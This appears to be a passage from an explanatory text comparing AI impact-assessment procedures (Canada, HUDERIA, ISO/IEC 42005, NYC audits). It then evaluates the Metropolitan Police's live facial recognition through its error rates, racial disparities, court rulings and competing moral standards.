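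The department also earns points for safeguards. If it gets at least 80% of the available safeguard points, the system's risk score falls by 15%. A system that scores 55% of the maximum is on the third level, but with enough safeguards its score drops to about 47%. That puts it on the second level, where no human has to make the final decision. Some of the safeguard points are for letting staff override the system, so promising an override may help to remove the requirement that a person make the final decision.

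Canada's procedure lets the government refuse a system. The head of the department must approve a system at the third level, and the Treasury Board, a committee of government ministers, must approve one at the fourth.

**HUDERIA** is a voluntary method adopted in 2024 by the Council of Europe, a 46-country organisation separate from the EU. It covers effects on democracy and the rule of law as well as on human rights, so it can include people who have never come across the system. Assessors first study the context to decide whether a full assessment is necessary. They consult those affected, then judge how serious, likely and reversible each harm is and how many people it would reach. Finally, they plan how to avoid or reduce the harm. The method can lead to a recommendation against using a system, but it gives no one the power to enforce this.

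**ISO/IEC 42005**, published in 2025 by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, is guidance for any organisation that develops or uses AI. It covers benefits and harms to individuals, groups and societies, including the effects of foreseeable misuse. Each organisation sets its own thresholds for sensitive and restricted uses and decides who must approve them. An organisation can use these rules to refuse a system, but a company with lenient rules can follow the guidance and approve almost anything.

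| | Covers non-users | Covers cumulative effects | Effect of human oversight | Who decides | Can the answer be no? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 27 | Yes | Only of one organisation's use | May exempt a system earlier | The organisation using it | Only if the organisation chooses or an authority steps in |
| Canada | Yes | Mostly of one system | Can lower the risk level | The department or ministers | Yes, at the upper levels |
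| HUDERIA | Yes | Partly, through effects on democracy | Counts as a safeguard | Whoever adopts the method | Yes, but only as advice |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Yes | Partly, through effects on society | The organisation decides | The organisation | Yes, under its own rules |

Each of the four procedures starts from a single system, so they are poorly suited to a problem like the link road. Someone would have to combine the assessments of many organisations and work out what would happen if all those organisations went ahead. A national authority that receives every Article 27 assessment could do this, though it has no explicit duty to.

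### How well assessments work

There is little direct evidence on whether AI impact assessments prevent harm, partly because they are new. Evidence on compliance is easier to find. In 2021 the Globe and Mail reported that Canada's defence department had used AI hiring tools from two companies without completing the required assessment.

Since 2023, New York City has required employers to commission and publish a yearly bias audit of certain hiring software. In *Null Compliance* (Lucas Wright, Roxana Muenster and colleagues, 2024), students checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audits. The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law, which applies only if software replaces human judgement or outweighs other factors. Employers decide for themselves whether their software meets that test, and one that says its managers make the real decision may not need an audit. The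 law therefore gives employers a reason to claim human control, but nobody checks how good that control is.

The city's enforcement was also weak. According to a 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller, city officials found one possible violation among 32 companies, while state auditors found at least 17 among the same companies.

Environmental impact assessments have a much longer record. Ralf Buckley's 1991 study of such assessments in Australia found that their testable numerical predictions were only 44% accurate on average. Matthew Cashmore and colleagues concluded in a 2004 review that assessments had a limited influence on how developers designed projects and whether governments approved them. Assessments can still be useful, since a small change to a dam or motorway can save a lot of land, and developers may have dropped the worst proposals before officials saw them because they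 expected them to fail. But the assessments' limited influence is a reason to doubt that a questionnaire will often stop owners from using a machine.

Some assessments are designed without the power to stop the action they assess. The US Supreme Court held in 1989 that the country's main environmental assessment law "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". An agency may therefore proceed with a harmful project once it has accurately described the damage. Publishing that description still helps, because opponents can use it in elections and in court.

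Researchers could test AI assessments more directly. A government could randomly choose which departments get an independent reviewer. Researchers could then compare how often departments with and without a reviewer change or abandon systems, and how many people later complain or win appeals, instead of counting completed forms, which would measure only paperwork.

### Who should decide

The organisation that wants to use a machine usually knows most about it and has the most to gain from its approval, so it makes sense for that organisation to supply much of the evidence and for someone else to decide. In medicine, companies already run most of the trials of their own drugs, but a regulator examines the data and can refuse approval. The same scrutiny would be too expensive for every spreadsheet with an AI feature, so the level of scrutiny should depend on how severe, widespread and permanent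 the harm could be.

The decision also has to be made at a level that includes most of the people affected. The self-employed translator can decide alone whether to record their own working day. A town council can decide on taxis, but it would have little power over a chatbot that people download from abroad. Two countries that share a fish stock need to decide together. Moving a decision to a higher level can also have a drawback, because more people can block it, as in Geneva.

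Experts should estimate how many jobs or friendships a machine will affect, but they have no special authority to decide how much a job matters compared with a friendship. Elected representatives have a better claim to decide that, though they may listen too much to the machine's owners, or to a majority that bears none of the harm. A panel of residents chosen by lot can include people who don't use the machine and would never join a lobby group, but voters cannot remove its members if they decide badly.

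People also need a way to challenge the decision after an elected government has made it. The Dutch parliament approved a law that let the government combine personal data from many agencies in a system called SyRI, which flagged people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. Officials then investigated and made the final decisions. The government used SyRI mainly in poor neighbourhoods. In 2020 a court in The Hague stopped the system. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but found that the law did not strike a fair balance with people's right to private life and left the system too hard to check.

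## A worked evaluation: police facial recognition checked by officers

Dutch officials investigated the people SyRI flagged before making a decision, and London police officers do much the same with live facial recognition. Software flags a face in a crowd, and an officer decides whether to stop the person. The Metropolitan Police (the Met) has used the system in ordinary policing since 2020. Officers control it fairly well, but people still disagree about whether London should have it.

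### How the cameras work

A camera films people as they walk past, usually from a marked police van. Software converts each face into data and compares it with the photographs on a watchlist of about 15,500 people. Each comparison gets a similarity score, and a high enough score produces an alert. Officers then compare the pictures and decide whether to approach the person. If nobody on the list matches, the system deletes the face data immediately.

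The High Court's *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (2026), a ruling on a challenge to the system, sets out the Met's rules. Police may use the cameras in crime hotspots and places where missing people are likely to be. They may also use the cameras to protect major events and sites such as airports, or to look for a particular person believed, based on intelligence, to be in the area. The watchlist can include suspects, people wanted by the courts, people under certain court orders, and missing people.

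### How often the cameras are wrong

The Met made 962 arrests with the system between September 2024 and September 2025, according to its *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* adds that the cameras scanned more than three million faces in that time and gave 10 false alerts. The table compares these figures with those from two later trials. Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* describes the first, which used cameras on street furniture in Croydon, south London. Carter's *Fraser Sampson questions British Transport Police Facial Recognition In London trial* (2026) describes the second, which a separate force, the British Transport Police, ran at London railway stations.

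| | Faces scanned | Arrests | False alerts | Faces per false alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met, September 2024 to September 2025 | Over 3 million | 962 | 10 | About 300,000 |
| Met in Croydon, October 2025 to March 2026 | 470,000 | 173 | 1 | 470,000 |
| British Transport Police at stations | Over 500,000 | 0 | 1 | Over 500,000 |

The Met's figures for calendar year 2025 are similar, with 3.5 million faces and 1,010 arrests (South East Londoner's *Live facial recognition*). A commuter who passes the cameras five times counts as five faces.

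In the first row, about 0.0003% of the faces scanned produced a false alert. The share of alerts that were false is much higher. A statistician at the Equality and Human Rights Commission, a public watchdog, analysed 130 deployments from the first eight months of that period. On average, the cameras correctly identified about nine people per deployment, or 0.06% of the watchlist. That makes roughly 1,200 correct alerts from 1.7 million faces. At the same rate, three million faces would produce about 2,100 correct alerts, so the ten false alerts would be about 0.5% of all alerts, or 1 in 200.

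The two rates differ so much because hardly anyone who walks past is on the watchlist. The rate per face divides the false alerts by the number of faces scanned, while the rate per alert divides them by the much smaller number of people flagged. The second rate therefore depends on how many people in the crowd are on the watchlist, as well as on how accurate the software is. Suppose the cameras scan three million people and wrongly flag 10. If they also correctly flag 2,000 people on the list, about 0.5% of the alerts are false, but if they correctly flag only 10, half of the alerts are false.

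The station trial is an extreme case. By June, the cameras had scanned 330,000 faces and produced one alert, which was false (Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026)). The trial had slightly fewer false alerts per face scanned than the Met, but 100% of its alerts were false. The first rate matters for someone deciding whether to walk past a camera, and the second for an officer about to stop someone.

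Even a correct alert often does not lead to an arrest. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used the system to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven of them for breaching their restrictions, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). The software had also recognised the other 79 correctly, so a count of mistaken identities would leave out their stops.

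### Accuracy tests and differences between groups

In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the Met's software at a similarity threshold of 0.6. The software wrongly flagged 1 face in 6,000 with 10,000 people on the watchlist, and 1 in 60,000 with 1,000 people on it. A longer list gives each passer-by more people to be mistaken for, so police can reduce these errors just by listing fewer people.

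The cameras have done better on the street than in the test. From January to early September 2024, they gave one false alert for every 33,435 faces, and 2.1% of alerts were false. The Met raised the threshold to 0.64 that July, which lowers the risk of a false alert but makes the software more likely to miss someone on the list.

According to the Met's evidence to the court, the laboratory found no statistically significant differences in accuracy by race or gender. But eight of the 10 false alerts in 2024–25 were for Black people. The Met told the BBC that the sample was very small and that any imbalance was not statistically significant.

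A small sample can give a significant result if the imbalance is large enough. About 13.5% of Londoners are Black. If Black people had made up 40% of those scanned, there would have been about a 1.2% chance that eight or more of the 10 false alerts were for Black people. If they had made up half, the chance would have been 5.5%. By the usual 5% standard, chance could explain the imbalance only if about half or more of the people scanned were Black. This calculation treats the errors as independent, which may be wrong if one photograph on the list caused several of them.

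The make-up of the watchlist could cause this disparity even if the software compares every pair of faces equally well. If the watchlist contains many young Black men, a young Black man in the crowd has more people to be mistaken for. The Met could check this by publishing the ethnic make-up of its watchlists and of the crowds it scans. Whatever the cause, most of these errors affected Black people.

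### One van or a permanent network

Evaluating one van on one afternoon is quite different from evaluating permanent cameras across a city, and London is moving towards permanent cameras. The Met plans to put them on Oxford Street in December (Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026)). The government is also paying to triple the number of vans in England and Wales. It is considering using the cameras at transport hubs to catch people who have entered the country illegally, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Home Office Plans Facial Recognition Rollout To Target Unlawful Re-Entry* (2026).

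In court, the two sides disagreed about how much of London the hotspot rule covers. The Met said the hotspots where it could place cameras cover only 7.6% of the city, while an expert for the claimants put the figure at 62%, including access routes. The figures differ partly because the expert measured the share of London's roads, while the Met seems to have measured the share of its total area, including rivers and back gardens. Neither figure measures the share of journeys that pass a camera, which matters more to the people making them. A few cameras at the busiest stations could scan a large part of the workforce even if they covered very little of London's area.

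Permanent cameras would also change who suffers from the errors. False alerts usually happen to people who look like someone on the list. A van might flag such a person once, but a camera on their way to work could flag them every morning until the police changed the list or learned to recognise them.

The baseline for either evaluation is the same officers working without the cameras. They could, for example, visit the addresses of wanted people or patrol the same streets on foot. An evaluator who used no policing as the baseline would credit the cameras with everything the officers do.

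### Whether the officers have real control

The Met's control looks good in many respects. A senior officer must authorise each deployment in writing, and a commander on the spot can stop it at any time. Under the policy, officers must not treat an alert as automatic grounds for a stop, and an alert alone is not supposed to justify an arrest. But officers are still expected to approach most of the people the system flags.

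Of the 10 people wrongly flagged in 2024–25, officers let four pass and spoke briefly to the other six (Thames Gazette's *Live Facial Recognition Use to be expanded in London*). They arrested none of them. This is encouraging because it shows that officers sometimes reject the software's alerts. But 10 cases are too few to measure automation bias. It is also hard to know how often officers dismiss a correct alert, since the person walks away without proving who they are.

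In February 2024 the cameras near London Bridge mistook Shaun Thompson, a Black volunteer who works to keep young people out of gangs, for his brother, who was wanted on a warrant. Officers stopped Thompson and asked him to prove who he was. When he declined to give his fingerprints, they threatened to arrest him, according to the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026). They let him go after checking their records on his brother and seeing a photograph of Thompson's passport.

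The sorting test is to consider what harm would remain if the machine and its operators worked exactly as intended. Under this test, Thompson's stop was a failure of control, because better software or more careful officers could have prevented it. Even with those improvements, police would still have scanned everyone else near London Bridge that day, so the scanning belongs in the societal-impact evaluation.

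Neil Basu, a former head of counter-terrorism policing, argues in the Home Office's announcement that the system will make people safer if a police officer makes the final decision and there are proper legal safeguards. An officer's decision protects people from wrongful arrest, but it comes after the scan, so it cannot protect anyone who objects to being scanned or who has stayed at home to avoid it.

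### Whose options change

The table lists the changes in people's options, compared with the same policing without cameras.

| Person | Option | With the cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Police officer | Find a wanted person in a crowd | Much easier |
| Person wanted for arrest | Walk down a busy street | Risks arrest |
| Person obeying a court order | Go out without having to talk to the police | More likely to be stopped |
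| Victim whose attacker is at large | See the attacker brought to court | More likely |
| Adult who has chosen to disappear | Start again elsewhere in London | Police may find them |
| Passer-by on no watchlist | Be in public unidentified | Depends on the police keeping to their rules |
| Passer-by who looks like a wanted person | Walk past the police | May have to prove who they are |
| Protester | Demonstrate without police knowing who they are | Must trust the rules, cover up or stay away |

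The sixth row is the hardest to judge. The system does not look up the names of people who aren't on the list, so in one sense they remain unidentified. A shopper on Oxford Street probably reveals more to the bank by paying with a card. But the police used to have no practical way to check every face in a crowd. Now their own rules are the main thing stopping them from adding to the list, say, everyone who attended a particular march.

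People can cover their faces to stay anonymous, but this may attract attention. Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch and the other claimant in the court case, said in a statement that she had seen officers stop people for doing this, and that one officer had called it suspicious while admitting it was legal. The court excluded the statement as irrelevant to the legal question, so it never tested the claim. JUSTICE, a law reform charity, has asked the government to drop a proposed offence of concealing one's identity at protests. A protester who could neither cover their face nor avoid the cameras would have to give up anonymity to attend.

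### Whether the cameras reduce crime

The arrests are the strongest evidence of a benefit. More than a quarter of the 962 arrests were of people involved in violence against women and girls, including suspected rapists. By then, the Met had made over 1,400 arrests with the system in total and had charged or cautioned more than 1,000 of the people arrested. Police would eventually have caught some of them anyway. In those cases the system only led to an earlier arrest, though that may still have prevented another attack.

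The evidence on crime rates is much weaker. During the six-month pilot in Croydon, crime in the area fell by 10.5% compared with a year earlier, and offences related to violence against women and girls fell by 21%. The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* (2026) presents both falls as results of the pilot, but there are several reasons to doubt that the cameras were the only cause.

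At one arrest every 35 minutes, 173 arrests take about 100 hours, so the cameras were on for only about 2% of the six months. They could still have reduced crime at other times, if the arrests took very active offenders off the streets or the cameras deterred others, but nobody has shown that they did. The Met also chose Croydon partly because crime there was high, and an unusually high figure often falls on its own. Crime may also have fallen in similar areas without cameras.

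An earlier academic study examined police trials in Britain and elsewhere in Europe. Its co-author Karen Yeung said that these trials had not provided clear evidence of operational benefits either, according to Solicitor News' *UK government consults on facial recognition legal framework amid privacy concerns*. It is reasonable to conclude that the cameras help the police catch wanted people, and that their effect on the crime rate is unknown.

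### Whether the cameras keep people away from protests

The cameras could discourage people from doing things they have a right to do, which lawyers call a chilling effect. Carlo told the court that she was active in a republican group that organised a demonstration at the King's coronation, but stayed away from it after the Met announced that it would use the cameras there. She also avoids the Notting Hill Carnival because of them. She is a leading campaigner against the technology, so she is not a typical Londoner, but some supporters of her campaign group may feel the same.

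In its own policy, the Met accepts that cameras at a protest may deter people from taking part, and it tells officers to consider this before every deployment. The Equality and Human Rights Commission thinks the police should need a stronger justification to use them at protests. These positions make a deterrent effect plausible, but neither body gave the court an estimate of how many people stay away.

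Better measurements exist for other kinds of surveillance. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that visits to Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism dropped suddenly after newspapers revealed in 2013 how widely American intelligence agencies monitored the internet. Reading these articles was legal, so the finding supports the idea that people avoid lawful activities if they think the authorities are watching. But a march is different from private reading because many marchers want the public to see them.

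The cameras might also encourage some people to go out. A woman whose former partner has been ordered to stay away from her may feel safer at a festival if the police can spot him. The Met's policy counts such reassurance as a benefit to people's rights. There is fair evidence that some people stay away, but almost none on how many do or whether others come in their place.

Researchers could find out more by telling a random half of a survey sample that police will use the cameras at an upcoming march, then asking everyone in the sample whether they plan to go. The survey would measure only intentions, but it would cost far less than the cameras.

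### Four moral standards

On the standard of total welfare, the result depends on how many arrests are additional, meaning they would not have happened otherwise, and how much people dislike being scanned. The Met scanned about 3,100 faces for each arrest. If only one arrest in three is additional, that is about 9,400 scans for each additional arrest. Leaving aside the cost of police time, if each scan is a burden worth 10p to the average person, an additional arrest costs the public about £940, which is well worth it if it prevents a rape. If the burden is worth £5, the cost is about £47,000, which would be hard to justify for arresting a shoplifter.

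A permanent network would probably have a worse ratio. Police would catch the people who are easiest to find with the first cameras and have fewer left to catch with later ones, while the number of scans kept growing.

Giving priority to the worse off does not clearly favour either side. Victims of violence have a strong claim to protection, and many of them are poor or live in dangerous neighbourhoods. Black Londoners, who already have reason to worry about police stops, seem to bear most of the false alerts. The cameras do best on this standard if police use them mainly to find violent offenders and correct the imbalance in false alerts, and badly if the watchlist fills up with people wanted for minor offences.

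Freedom as non-domination requires that nobody has arbitrary power over others, so it matters who makes the rules. The High Court found that the Met's policy leaves individual officers little room to act arbitrarily. But the Met wrote the policy and can rewrite it. For example, it chose to define hotspots as the worst quarter of small areas in each part of London rather than the worst tenth. To meet the non-domination standard, the cameras need limits that the police cannot change by themselves.

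Some people believe that everyone has a right not to have the police check their identity without a reason to suspect them. If this right is absolute, the cameras are unacceptable however many rapists they help the police catch. But European human rights law lets governments interfere with privacy if the interference has a proper legal basis and is proportionate to a legitimate aim.

### What the courts and the government have decided

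In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled in favour of Ed Bridges, who had challenged South Wales Police's use of the cameras. It found that the force had too much freedom to decide whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras. The Met's 2024 policy is more detailed, and on 21 April 2026 the High Court rejected Thompson and Carlo's claim that it still gave officers too much freedom.

The Met won, but the challenge was narrow. The claimants did not argue that the cameras were unlawful in principle or that the policy was disproportionate, and the court stressed that it was not judging the merits of the technology. The legal scholar Page (2026) notes in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that the case left significant questions open. Thompson's supporters are seeking backing for an appeal, according to Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition fight*.

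The Met's commissioner, Mark Rowley, called the ruling an important victory for public safety (Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*). He argues that policing will fail if police are not allowed to use technology to keep pace with criminals (Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones*, 2026). This is a good reason to let police try new tools, but it does not show that live facial recognition is worth having.

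Civil-liberties groups disagree about what the government should do. Big Brother Watch wants it to stop police from using the cameras, which it says treat millions of innocent people as suspects. Liberty's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* would allow them for a short list of purposes set by law, with independent approval, on the model of the EU's AI Act. JUSTICE wanted the government to pause the new vans until its public consultation had finished.

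On 4 November 2026 the government announced that it would legislate. Police would have to show that they believed wanted people could be in the area, and independent testers would check the software for bias. A new watchdog could ask a court to stop a force that broke the rules. These plans would answer part of the objection about domination, because the Met could no longer set all its own limits.

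Much depends on details that the government has not published. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, supports the plan but asks in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) how the law will define proportionality and whether the watchdog will have enough money. As of mid-November, the government had not yet introduced the planned Police Reform Bill in Parliament. A requirement that people wanted by police "could be present" at a location might rule out very few places, because in a city of nine million they could be almost anywhere.

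Public opinion does not settle the matter either. The government's consultation found strong support for the cameras and a wish for stronger safeguards, while most Londoners polled in the summer had concerns about things like errors, racial bias and privacy (Jaffer, 2026, *'Orwellian mass surveillance'*). Many people probably support the cameras and also have concerns about them.

### The verdicts

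The table gives the verdict that each set of assumptions supports.

| Assumptions | Occasional vans | Permanent cameras across London |
|---|---|---|
| Total welfare matters, and the cameras lead to many more serious arrests | Allow | Allow only where the extra arrests outweigh the extra scans |
| Total welfare matters, and the same officers would do as well without cameras | Refuse | Refuse |
| The worse off come first | Allow for violent crime, if police correct the racial imbalance | Refuse unless the most vulnerable clearly gain |
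| Nobody should have arbitrary power over others | Allow once the law fixes the limits | Refuse unless an independent body approves each site and watchlist |
| Everyone has an absolute right not to be checked without suspicion | Refuse | Refuse |

The case for occasional vans is reasonably good, provided Parliament limits the watchlists and keeps the cameras away from protests unless there is a serious threat. The case for a permanent network is much weaker, because the benefits found so far come from short deployments and the effect on protest could grow as the cameras become harder to avoid.

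We don't know how many serious offenders the same officers would have caught, or how many crimes they would have prevented, without the cameras. Knowing this would change these verdicts more than any other missing fact. If the officers would have done about as well without the cameras, everyone except the company that supplies the software has a reason to oppose using them. If they would have done far worse, a complete ban is much harder to justify, except to people who believe the cameras violate an absolute right.

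The Met is well placed to find out because it already divides London into a fixed grid of 400-metre-wide hexagons and scores each one for crime. It could take 100 hexagons that qualify as hotspots, choose 50 at random for officers with cameras, and send the same number of officers without cameras to the other 50. After a year, it could compare arrests for serious offences and changes in crime between the two groups, including changes in neighbouring hexagons in case offenders had moved there.
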